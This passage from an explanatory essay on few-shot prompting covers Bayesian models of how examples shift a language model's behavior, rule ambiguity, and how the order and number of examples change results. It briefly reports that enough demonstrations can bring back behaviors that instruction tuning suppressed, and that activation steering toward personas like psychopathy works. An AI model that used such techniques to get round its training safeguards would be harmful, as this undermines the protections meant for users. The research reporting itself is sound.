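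After n examples, Bayes' rule gives the two candidates the weights ρ₊P₊ⁿ and ρ₋P₋ⁿ. The predicted probability of one more example of the same kind is the average of P₊ and P₋ under those weights:

P(next example) = [ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)]

The formula adds K, which measures how efficiently the model learns from each example, because examples differ in length and in how much they reveal. With no examples, the formula gives an average of P₊ and P₋ weighted by the priors alone. As n grows, the prediction approaches its ceiling, P₊. The fitted values therefore show whether a model does badly because its prior for the task is low or because it can't do the task well.

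Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models trained on the kind of synthetic text that Xie and colleagues used. They had made all five tasks equally common in training, so the fitted priors should have been equal, and they roughly were. They then fitted the law to the first 5% of the points on each curve and used it to predict the rest. The typical error was 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for the best rival formula.

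The results for real models are less clear. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the typical error was about 16%, and most differences between the Bayesian law and its rivals were not statistically significant, so Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

The law also gives a possible explanation of what instruction tuning does. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning and found that the tuned version had a lower prior for the behaviors that the training discourages, but enough examples still brought those behaviors back. A model that never does something unprompted may still be able to learn it from examples.

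### Belief dynamics

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes a formula in which later examples can count for less than earlier ones. It also includes a second way to control a model, activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to push its output toward a chosen behavior. The formula gives the log odds of the demonstrated behavior, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds in its favor:

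log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

- N is the number of demonstrations.
- b is the log odds before any demonstrations, so it is negative when the prior is against the behavior.
- γ is the strength of the evidence. When α is 0, it is the amount each demonstration adds to the log odds.
- α is a discount between 0 and 1. At 0 every demonstration counts in full, and at 0.5 the evidence grows with the square root of N.
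- m is the strength of the steering, and a is the effect of one unit of it.

The probability of the behavior is then 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)), an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Without steering or a discount, this is Bayes' rule written in logarithms, and γ equals K·ln(P₊/P₋) in Arora and colleagues' notation. The discount is based on earlier studies, which found that real models gain less from additional examples than an ideal Bayesian learner would.

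Even odds correspond to log odds of zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point, where the demonstrated behavior becomes the more likely one:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. Each demonstration asks whether the model would make a given statement and answers yes or no as the persona would. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 128 and used 29 steering strengths, then fitted a, b, γ and α for each persona. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.98 for probabilities on held-out data and 0.97 for crossover points.

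The researchers repeated the test with flipped labels on financial news, rotating "positive", "neutral" and "negative" so that each word took on another's meaning. The out-of-sample correlation was 0.96, but the model needed "substantially more shots" than it did for the personas. They had chosen those personas because they expected 128 demonstrations or fewer to be enough. In the formula, a lower b, a smaller γ or a larger α could each explain the need for more shots, and only the full curve can show which one does.

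These correlations don't show that the formula can predict the effect of more demonstrations than were tested, because the held-out data used the same numbers of demonstrations as the fit and differed only in steering strength. The formula also describes averages over 100 random prompts, and a single prompt may behave differently. Steering worked as predicted only within limits, since very strong steering reduced the answers to chance.

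Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, used a similar formula to study where the prior comes from. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words produced by random walks on a ring or a four-by-four grid, and the model had to predict a valid next word. The grid takes more information to describe (96 bits against 64), and its fitted prior was lower, so the model needed more text to pick it up. Complex rules may therefore start with lower priors, but with only two shapes, the experiment can't separate complexity from other differences between a ring and a grid. The researchers also found signs that the model copies local patterns as well as inferring the overall structure, so a good Bayesian fit doesn't mean that the model uses only Bayesian inference.

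### An illustration, and why the switch looks sudden

Suppose the prior odds against the demonstrated rule are 1,000 to 1, and each example is twice as probable under that rule as under the usual one. If the examples are independent and count in full, ten of them multiply the odds in its favor by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the odds about even. In the symbols above, b is −ln 1,000, γ is ln 2 and α is 0.

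If the evidence grows only with the square root of the number of examples (α = 0.5), the same effect requires about 100 examples. The table shows how many examples each case needs to reach the same odds.

| Examples, each counting in full | Examples, square-root growth | Odds for the demonstrated rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 25 | 32 to 1,000 | 3% |
| 7 | 49 | 128 to 1,000 | 11% |
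| 10 | 100 | 1,024 to 1,000 | 51% |
| 13 | 169 | 8,192 to 1,000 | 89% |
| 15 | 225 | 32,768 to 1,000 | 97% |

In the first column, every example doubles the odds, so the tenth has the same effect on the odds as any other. But the first five examples raise the probability by only 3 percentage points, while the six from the eighth to the thirteenth raise it by 78. The usual ways of testing make the change look even sharper. Researchers often double the number of examples at each step, and here the probability would jump from 20% with 8 examples to 98% with 16. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, all its answers switch from the old rule to the new one at the crossover.

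The second column shows how slow learning can look like a permanent limit. A prompt with room for only 50 examples would leave the model at about 12%, with little visible progress over the last dozen examples. Kossen and colleagues may have found a real ceiling on flipped labels, or their models may have been learning slowly and needed more examples than fit in the prompt. The belief-dynamics formula rules out a ceiling because its probability always approaches 100% with enough examples, but the law of Arora and colleagues allows one.

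### What an author can forecast

If the formula holds for a given model and task, someone writing a prompt can use it to estimate how many examples an unusual rule will need and whether they will fit. They first need to measure the prior, which is the probability of the demonstrated answer when the prompt has no demonstrations. A prior of 0.1% gives b ≈ −6.9.

Estimating the discount requires at least two more measurements, for example with 4 and with 16 demonstrations, each averaged over many random prompts. α is 0 if the log odds have risen four times as far by the 16th example as by the fourth, and 0.5 if they have risen only twice as far. The estimate has to be accurate because small changes in α move the crossover a long way. With the numbers from the illustration, an α of 0.75 would put it at nearly 10,000 examples.

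These measurements require the model's probabilities, not just its accuracy. If a provider doesn't reveal them, the author has to estimate them by sampling many answers and counting. A strong prior requires many samples, because an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears only about once in a thousand.

When the forecast is discouraging, weakening the prior may be easier than adding examples. In the illustration, cutting the odds against the rule from 1,000 to 1 to 100 to 1 reduces the examples needed from 10 to 7, or from about 100 to about 44 with square-root growth. An author with access to the model's internal state can weaken the prior by steering, and other authors may be able to do so with neutral labels. Either way, the author should test the forecast on a larger set of examples before relying on it. The best evidence that these laws can predict the effect of further examples is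 the 5% test of Arora and colleagues, which used only small models trained on synthetic text.

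## Which rule the model picks when the examples fit several

The forecasts above assume that the examples favor one rule over the others. Underspecified examples fit several rules equally well, and the prompt's author may not notice because they were thinking of only one.

Suppose a company wants a model to sort support messages into "urgent" and "normal". An employee takes eight messages from last week's inbox as demonstrations. The four urgent ones all come from angry customers with a payment problem, and the four normal ones are calm questions about something else. At least four rules fit all eight examples:

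| New message | Urgent if angry | Urgent if about a payment | Urgent if both | Urgent if either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You charged me twice, you crooks!" | urgent | urgent | urgent | urgent |
| "How do I change my username?" | normal | normal | normal | normal |
| "Hello, I think you charged me twice in May." | normal | urgent | normal | urgent |
| "Your new logo is hideous. Who approved this?" | urgent | normal | normal | urgent |

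The rules agree on the first two messages, which resemble the demonstrations. The model would get a perfect score on a test made up of such messages no matter which rule it had picked.

As with the film reviews that started with *I*, more examples of the same kind don't help the model choose between the rules. Suppose its prior favors the anger rule over the payment rule by 9 to 1. The odds are still 9 to 1 after eight or eight thousand angry payment messages marked "urgent".

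Suppose the examples also include the calm message about a double charge, marked "urgent", and 5% of labels are errors. That label has a probability of 95% under B and 5% under A, a ratio of 19 to 1. The odds of A to B become 9 to 19, which cuts the probability of A from 90% to about 32%. A second such example makes the odds 9 to 361 and cuts the probability to about 2%.

These two examples also fit the rule "urgent if the message is angry or about a payment", because that rule marks calm payment messages as urgent too. To single out the payment rule, the author also needs an angry message about something else, marked "normal".

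### A preference for simple rules

Examples that fit two specific rules leave the odds between them unchanged, but examples that fit both a simple rule and a flexible family of rules favor the simple one. Suppose the alternative to "urgent if angry" is a family of 16 rules, one for each possible way to label four messages. If all four labels match the anger rule, only one member of the family still fits, so the labels favor the anger rule by 16 to 1.

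Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, found that small transformers prefer the simpler rule when two fit. They trained the models on sequences from two kinds of random process. In the simpler kind, each symbol depends only on the one before it, and in the other it depends on the previous three. Any process of the simpler kind can also be written as one of the second kind, but when a sequence came from the simpler kind, the models predicted the next symbol from the last one alone. GPT-4 showed the same preference on strings of binary digits. The examples fitted both "copy the first digit" and "take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth", and GPT-4 consistently copied the first digit.

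In the support example, "angry" and "about a payment" are roughly equally simple, so the choice depends on which property the model has a stronger tendency to use.

### What GPT-3 preferred

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured which rule GPT-3 and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 tend to pick when the examples fit two. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations in which two features of a text, such as its sentiment and its topic, always went together. For example, eight might be positive film reviews labeled "1" and eight negative restaurant reviews labeled "0". The labels and the layout gave no hint of the task.

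The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 texts in which the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Each answer matches exactly one of the two features, so the share of answers that match a feature shows how strongly the model prefers it, and 50% means no preference. They shuffled the demonstrations, averaged the results over three sets, and corrected for any overall bias toward "0" or "1".

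When example reviews fit both a sentiment rule and a rule based on length, final punctuation, words in capitals, or the presence of a word such as "food", GPT-3 followed sentiment 92 to 98% of the time and text-davinci-002 about 98 to 99%. When the other rule was based on topic, GPT-3 followed sentiment only 56% of the time, compared with 92% for text-davinci-002. For comments, neither model had a clear preference between toxicity and features such as length or the group mentioned.

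The models differed most on pairs of texts. When one candidate rule was whether the first sentence implies the second, GPT-3 followed it 32% of the time and text-davinci-002 66%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, GPT-3 followed the correct answer 38% of the time and text-davinci-002 73%. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. GPT-3 may also have appeared to prefer features like word overlap because it couldn't judge implication well enough to use it as a rule.

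The researchers next tried to steer the models toward one feature, using four methods separately:

- Separating examples: they replaced half of the demonstrations with ones that fit only the intended feature.
- Label words: they replaced "1" and "0" with words for the feature, such as "short" and "long".
- Instruction: they described the intended rule at the top of the prompt.
- Explanations: they added a reason to each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1."

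The table gives the share of text-davinci-002's answers, in percent, that followed the intended feature when its rival was sentiment.

| Intended feature | No help | Separating examples | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 |
| Short or long | 1.4 | 23.9 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 |
| Words in capitals | 1.6 | 43.8 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 |
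| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 |

Separating examples worked almost perfectly for topic and hardly at all for punctuation. The likely reason they failed for punctuation is that the model barely considered final punctuation as a possible rule. A strong prior is an unlikely explanation, because with a 5% error rate, eight separating examples multiply the odds by 19⁸, or about 17 billion. But Bayes' rule can't raise the weight of a rule that starts with none, so the arithmetic for the support messages applies only if the intended rule is among those the model considers.

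These results come from two models that OpenAI offered in January 2023, and the researchers chose the features by hand. The method remains useful even if these preferences have changed, because it can test any model on any pair of rules.

### The same puzzles for people and models

People also have to guess when examples are ambiguous. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave people and language models sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions an animal and an outdoor location. The correct label, X or Y, depended on only one of these features. The benchmark had six features in three pairs.

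In the first experiment, two labeled examples fitted both features, and an instruction either named the right feature or replaced its name with "[category withheld]". When the name was withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as they should when nothing indicates which feature is right. The exception was the negation task, where people always guessed correctly that the label depended on whether the sentence contained a word like "not", so they evidently have strong priors of their own. When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did almost as well. The GPT-3 base model did poorly despite its size, as did smaller instruction-tuned models.

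In the second experiment, the instruction never named the feature, but participants saw up to 20 examples, one at a time. An ideal learner guesses until the examples separate the two features and then makes no more mistakes. The features varied independently, so six random examples have only a 1 in 32 chance of still fitting both. Text-davinci-002 did better than the 96 human participants, though some of the humans may have been tired or distracted. Every model fell well short of the ideal learner.

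Training can improve this skill. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks, and it then did about as well as text-davinci-002 on the other two. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not improve performance.

In a more realistic test, text-davinci-002 wrote commands to create cloud storage for named people. Both demonstrations had Japanese names and placed the storage in Japan. For people with other names, the model sometimes kept that region and sometimes changed it, with changes far more common for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. A user could easily miss a wrong region, because it is a small part of a long command. After one more demonstration with, for example, a Greek name, the model handled other Greek names almost perfectly.

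### Ambiguous and identifying examples

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) uses cities to illustrate the problem. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", which give different answers for the United States. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" fit only the second rule.

To measure the effect, the researchers used two tasks, naming the sport associated with a country and naming a person associated with a company, such as its founder. For each task, they compared two pools of ten examples. The examples in the ambiguous pool had several plausible explanations, while those in the identifying pool pointed more clearly to one. Each prompt showed two, four or eight examples from one pool, and the test questions came from the same list in both conditions. The table gives the accuracy of two Qwen3 models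 in percent, listing results for ambiguous examples first and identifying examples second.

| Task and model size | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, 30 billion weights | 12.2 / 17.6 | 15.1 / 41.0 | 16.4 / 55.9 |
| Sports, 235 billion weights | 26.5 / 42.1 | 26.7 / 54.2 | 20.2 / 60.2 |
| People, 30 billion weights | 73.5 / 90.8 | 77.5 / 95.0 | 82.0 / 99.0 |
| People, 235 billion weights | 71.3 / 94.0 | 70.8 / 93.1 | 64.8 / 84.5 |

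Identifying examples gave higher accuracy than ambiguous ones in every comparison. On sports, two identifying examples did better than eight ambiguous ones, and the gap between the two kinds widened as the number of examples grew. On people, the gap stayed at roughly 17 to 23 points, and the larger model did worse with eight examples than with two, whichever pool they came from.

The pools contained different pairs, so they may have differed in other ways, such as how familiar they were to the models. A second experiment avoids this problem by using addition, subtraction and multiplication on the numbers 0 to 16, with results that wrap around, as the possible tasks. In the examples, 5% of the answers were wrong. The input (0, 0) gives 0 under all three tasks, so it adds nothing to the log odds. An input that gives a different result under each adds 5.41 on average. When Tong and colleagues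 trained small transformers on these tasks and showed them eight examples, the average error in identifying the task was 6% if every example separated the tasks and 45% if only about a quarter did.

### Finding the rival rules

One way to find rival rules before relying on a prompt is to list the properties of each example, including seemingly irrelevant ones such as length, punctuation, source and the names it contains, and compare them with the labels. Any property that matches the labels perfectly is a rival. In the support prompt, "angry" and "about a payment" would both match.

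A model can suggest further candidates if the author asks it to state the rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids demonstrate a transformation. They classified the stated rules as intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, or inconsistent with them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their color, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer from an unintended rule.

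The best models in that study solved about as many of the text puzzles as people (77% for OpenAI's o3, 73% for people), but they found the intended rule considerably less often than people did. The rule a model stated matched its answer in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined. Other models have been less dependable, so a stated rule still needs to be tested. Text-davinci-002 often couldn't name the feature in Tamkin and colleagues' puzzles even after 20 examples, and GPT-4o's hypotheses about real datasets hardly depended on the examples it was given.

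A prompt's author can find out which rule the model follows by testing it on inputs for which the candidate rules give different answers. A good way to make these inputs is to change one property of a real message, for example by rewriting an angry complaint about a double charge in a polite tone. The author might write 20 calm messages about payments and 20 angry messages about other things. If the model marks nearly all of the first group urgent and nearly all of the second normal, it is following the rule that payment messages are urgent. If it marks both groups urgent about half the time, the prompt doesn't reliably select either rule. This test can't detect a rule that nobody thought of.

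### More examples or a written rule?

If the model follows the wrong rule, the prompt's writer can add examples where the rules give different answers, or state the intended rule in words. In Si and colleagues' tests, which worked better depended on the model. The figures below are average percentage-point gains in the share of answers that followed the intended feature. The "usual task" is the one each dataset was made for, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

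| Model and intended feature | Separating examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, usual task | +12.9 | +1.6 |
| GPT-3, other feature | +18.6 | −2.4 |
| Text-davinci-002, usual task | +9.4 | +12.2 |
| Text-davinci-002, other feature | +21.1 | +24.2 |

Instructions were nearly useless for the base model but slightly better than separating examples for the instruction-tuned one.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026) found a much larger advantage for words over examples in models that accept images. The researchers combined different objects in one picture, for example one in the top half and another in the bottom half, and asked the models which of 16 names best described it. When the question named the relevant half, four open models chose the object there at least 99.8% of the time. Five solved examples mostly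 failed to convey the rule, even though every example distinguished between the possible rules. Gemma-4-12B chose the bottom object more than 90% of the time whether the examples favored the bottom or the top.

To find out why, the researchers asked the models to explain the pattern in the examples. When the rule was to name the object in the foreground or the background, the models usually described both objects but stated the rule in at most 5% of cases. When a word was printed over a picture and the rule was to choose the word, they stated the rule in 74 to 100% of cases but followed it in only 2.5 to 39.1%.

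This comparison somewhat favors instructions over examples, because the researchers used an automated search to improve the instructions but picked the examples at random. The four models were also fairly small, with at most about 12 billion weights, and saw only five examples. Even when the question asked for the foreground object, the models chose it only 55 to 76% of the time.

For an instruction-tuned model and a rule that is easy to name, a written rule is the better first attempt. It can also explicitly exclude the rival rule: "Mark a message urgent if it reports a payment problem, whatever its tone." Examples that distinguish the candidate rules are more useful for a base model, or for a boundary that is hard to put into words, such as whether a question about the refund policy counts as a payment problem. A prompt can combine the two methods if the examples don't contradict the instruction,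 but Si and colleagues tested each method alone, so their results don't show how much combining them would add. Checking whether a remedy has worked requires new calm messages about payment problems and new angry messages about other things, because every candidate rule gets the original eight examples right.

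## How the choice, order and number of examples change the result

Two people with the same rule in mind, such as marking payment problems urgent, might choose different messages as examples, arrange them differently, type a colon instead of an arrow, or use four examples instead of twelve. These prompts often produce different answers, so examples are not a fully reliable specification. The size of the difference depends heavily on the model and the task.

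### Order, answer bias and layout

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 leaned toward answers that were frequent among the examples, came near the end of the prompt, or were common words in general. To correct for this bias, they replace the new input with something empty, such as "N/A", record the probability of each label, and divide the probabilities for real inputs by these figures. Suppose the model gives "positive" 70% and "negative" 30% for "N/A". If a real review then gets 60% and 40%, dividing gives 0.86 and 1.33. These rescale to 39% and 61%, so the corrected answer is "negative".

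Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) changed only the order of the examples in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. Depending on the order, accuracy ranged from close to the best results of the time to no better than guessing, and a good order for one model was not necessarily good for another. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied punctuation, spacing and other details of layout in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Accuracy differed by as much as 76 points between layouts with the same meaning.

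Randomly reordering the examples matters less in long prompts. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested mostly 7-billion-parameter models on five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels. On every dataset, shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. The choice of examples also mattered less. On a set of banking questions, choosing the examples that shared the most words with the new input beat random choice by 51.5 points with one example, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500.

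Grouping the examples by label, by contrast, mattered more in longer prompts. It made little difference in short ones, where most labels appear only once or twice, but at 1,169 examples it lowered accuracy on the 151-label dataset by 25.7 points. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model needs to process examples with different labels close together. A long run of one label also resembles the prompts in which every example had the same label, which led small models to repeat a single answer. Spreadsheets often come sorted by category, so it is worth shuffling the rows before pasting them into a prompt.

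### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found that even a correctly labeled example can do serious damage. They gave instruction-tuned models 32 film-review examples, edited some to change their sentiment, and updated the labels to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, but it becomes negative when "can" changes to "can't". The prompt also told the models to label sentiment.

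With all 32 examples edited, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B. Accuracy hardly changed for the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models. As a control, the researchers replaced the reviews with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east". This did much less harm, so the models had not simply lost track of the task.

Qiu and colleagues distinguish an example's correctness from its utility, which they define as

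utility = error rate without the example − error rate with it

An example that raises the error rate from 10% to 14% has a utility of −4 percentage points, even if its label is correct. Unlike correctness, which depends only on the example and the rule, utility also depends on the model, the other examples and the inputs the model will receive.

The researchers think this happens because many negated sentences lead the model to expect reversals. Copying from similar examples, one of the mechanisms proposed for in-context learning, would have the same effect. An edited review shares most of its words with the original but has the opposite label, so a model that labels a new review by matching it to similar examples would often get it wrong.

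The effect was smaller in logic problems, where the edits added distracting facts and shuffled the premises but left the solution unchanged. With eight edited examples, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9% on the hardest problems, slightly below the 53.0% it scored with no examples. Even unedited examples did not always help. Qwen3.5-9B scored 71.5% with them and 73.3% without them.

Position also mattered, but its effect differed between models. With 24 of the 32 film reviews edited, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.4% when the edited ones came first and 97.1% when they came last. Llama-2-7B scored 81.1% and 77.6%, respectively. A rule such as "put the best examples last" would therefore help Llama-2-7B and hurt Llama-3.1-8B.

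### How many examples?

In Bertsch and colleagues' tests, more examples nearly always helped. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of one long-context version of Llama 2 by 36.8 points on average. Most of the datasets had at least 50 labels, so a prompt with 10 examples could not show all the permitted answers. Two of the strongest models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, stopped gaining accuracy fairly early on the 151-label dataset, though they kept producing fewer invalid labels as examples were added.

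Results are much less regular with small numbers of examples. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics. The instruction listed the topics and asked for only the topic name. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the topics. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the articles on a topic and rarely assigns that topic to other articles.

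| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

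The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini are small enough to be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly with one example, then lost nearly all of the gain with eight. Without examples, Llama 3.3 70B had the best score of the five models, but two examples cut its score from 0.907 to 0.635.

Dwivedi and Soni propose that a few examples make Llama 3.3 70B deliberate when it should simply answer, and that more examples return it to short answers. A simpler explanation may be that the model scored lowest with one, two or three examples because so few can't cover all four topics. But missing topics would not explain why it stayed well below its starting point with five and eight examples. The study also used a fixed set of examples, sorted by topic, so its results can't separate the effect of how many examples were used from the effect of which articles were chosen. The choice of articles may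 also explain why Llama 4 Scout's scores rose and fell as examples were added.

Other studies found large average gains. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion weights on Ukrainian text, and ten gave usable answers. Examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 points when the task was to identify the topic of a news item, but by only 3.4 points when it was to predict the outcome of a court case. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that lost accuracy on both tasks. Its loss on news was 2.5 points, or five answers out of 204, which could easily be due to chance.

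*Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026), a related study of seven models, found much larger losses on court outcomes. With three examples, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 67.8% for Qwen3 235B and from 96.0% to 83.2% for Nemotron Super 3. Accuracy rose slightly for three of the seven models.

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared prompts containing four examples with prompts containing none on five datasets covering news topics, question types, sentiment, irony and sarcasm. With the examples, GPT-5.2, a stronger commercial model, gained between 0.6 and 3.6 points of accuracy. Qwen3-8B's results ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 13.6.

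### Why the studies disagree

A model that does badly without examples has more to gain from them. In Ovcharov's news task, examples raised Mistral 7B's score from 6.9% to 54.4%. Random guessing among the seven topics would score about 14%, so without examples the model was probably failing to answer in the required form, and much of its gain may have come from learning the format. The same could be true of Llama 3.1 8B's gain from 0.525 to 0.865. GPT-5.2 scored between 82% and 95% without examples, which left less room to improve.

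Examples can raise or lower accuracy depending on how the prompt asks for the answer. Four examples lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy at naming the type of a question from 80.2% to 77.2% when it answered directly, but raised it from 78.9% to 87.0% when it reasoned step by step first. On sarcasm, asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples helped more (from 32.1% to 58.6%) than giving four examples without reasoning (to 43.9%).

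Ovcharov's two legal tests differ in what the models could learn from the text. In the 12-model study, the models had to predict the outcome from at most 1,500 characters of the facts, and each example contained only 300 characters of a document that is typically thousands of characters long. That is probably too little to show why a court ruled as it did, which may explain the small gain. In the seven-model study, the models read the full decision, including the ruling, so they scored 87 to 96% without examples and had little room to improve.

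The examples in the seven-model study also did not reflect how common each outcome was. The court had granted the claim in 84% of the cases, but Ovcharov favored the rarer outcomes when choosing the three examples. A model that leaned toward the outcomes it had just seen would lose accuracy. Ovcharov reports that further tests ruled out the choice of examples as the cause, and blames Ukrainian-language examples in general. That is hard to accept as a general explanation, because Ukrainian examples helped nine of the ten models on news in the 12-model study.

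#### Reading the answers

Many benchmarks use a parser, a short program that extracts the answer from the model's text. Examples change how a model phrases its answers, so a strict parser can make a change in wording look like a change in ability. Dwivedi and Soni measured an F1 of 0.256 for Llama 3.3 70B at five examples with their original parser, and 0.785 with a corrected one.

Their explanation of the error is puzzling, however, because they say the original parser missed labels inside longer sentences, but the code they print searches for a label anywhere in the text. They also limited answers to 20 tokens, and their sample sentence would reach that limit before the topic appeared. The corrected curve is more plausible than the original, but its exact shape deserves some caution.

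*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case, using grade-school math problems. The example solutions ended with four hash signs and a number, and a strict parser looked for that pattern. With one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 3.0% under this parser, but 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state the final number from the same solutions. With 16 examples, the strict parser's score rose to 81.1%, while the score from asking the model fell slightly, to 84.5%. The strict parser's scores alone would wrongly suggest that the model had become much better at math.

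#### Prompt length, compressed weights and the best of several tries

Examples also lengthen a prompt, by a factor of five to eight in Ovcharov's 12-model study. To isolate the effect of length, Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length and measured how far the model's internal state moved just before the answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, random text moved the state 79% as far as real examples did. Models whose state moved more because of the examples' content tended to gain more accuracy on news, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten models, or 0.50 without the most influential model.

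Ovcharov then blocked Llama 3.3 70B's attention to the examples as it gave its answer. Its accuracy on news rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% it had scored without examples. Ovcharov concludes that the examples' content harms this model's performance, but the rise is seven more correct answers out of 204.

Llama 3.3 70B was also the only model that Ovcharov ran with 4-bit quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision. The 12-model study therefore can't show whether the model's problem comes from its design or from the compression. The model also lost accuracy when Dwivedi and Soni ran it through a commercial hosting service, and when Ovcharov did so in the other legal study. So quantization probably isn't the whole explanation, unless both services compressed the model too.

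Some favorable results are partly due to selecting the best score. *TransMode-LLM* (2026), a study of how people choose to travel, reports that prompts with examples beat a prompt without them in 13 of 16 setups. But for each setup, the comparison used whichever of five example counts, from 1 to 10, had worked best. Even if examples had no effect, the best of five equally noisy scores would beat a single score without examples five times in six, or about 13 times in 16. The count of 13 is therefore weak evidence that examples help, although luck is unlikely to explain the largest gain of 42.9%.

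### Worked solutions for models that already reason

Worked solutions became popular because early models tended to give an answer without working it out. Later models often write out their steps unprompted, and a human's solution can make them use a less suitable style. Pushkin and colleagues gave three models up to 16 randomly chosen examples. The table shows accuracy in percent. For prompts with examples, it gives the best result across the different numbers of examples.

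| Model | Problem only | Human-written solutions | "Let's think step by step", no examples | Solutions by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 74.2 | 86.1 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 87.6 | 90.9 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 80.3 | 81.4 | 84.4 |

Using human-written solutions as examples lowered the score of Mathstral, a model trained specifically for mathematics, by almost 10 points. These solutions raised the score of Llama, a general-purpose model, by 13 points, but a single instruction to think step by step raised it slightly more. Most of Mathstral's loss disappeared when the examples were the models' own correct solutions. This suggests that the style of the human-written solutions caused most of the loss, since the presence of examples did little harm in itself.

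*LittleLearner* (2026) similarly found that the style of the examples affected the score of a 5-billion-weight chat model. The researchers kept the example questions the same and changed how the solutions were written. Solutions in ordinary prose raised the score above what the model got without examples, while every other style, including bare equations, lowered it.

These models are much smaller than today's leading reasoning models. There is less evidence on larger models, and it is less negative. Four examples improved GPT-5.2's results on all five of Guo and colleagues' datasets, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but those datasets tested classification rather than mathematics.

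### When accuracy stays the same but the answers change

A change to the prompt can alter individual answers even when average accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and reordering the examples makes ten wrong answers right and ten right answers wrong. Accuracy is still 80%, but a fifth of the answers have changed. If the task is to sort customer messages by urgency, that matters to a customer whose urgent message the model now marks as normal.

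Two measures separate these effects. If Δᵢ is the change in the model's chance of answering question *i* correctly, then over N questions

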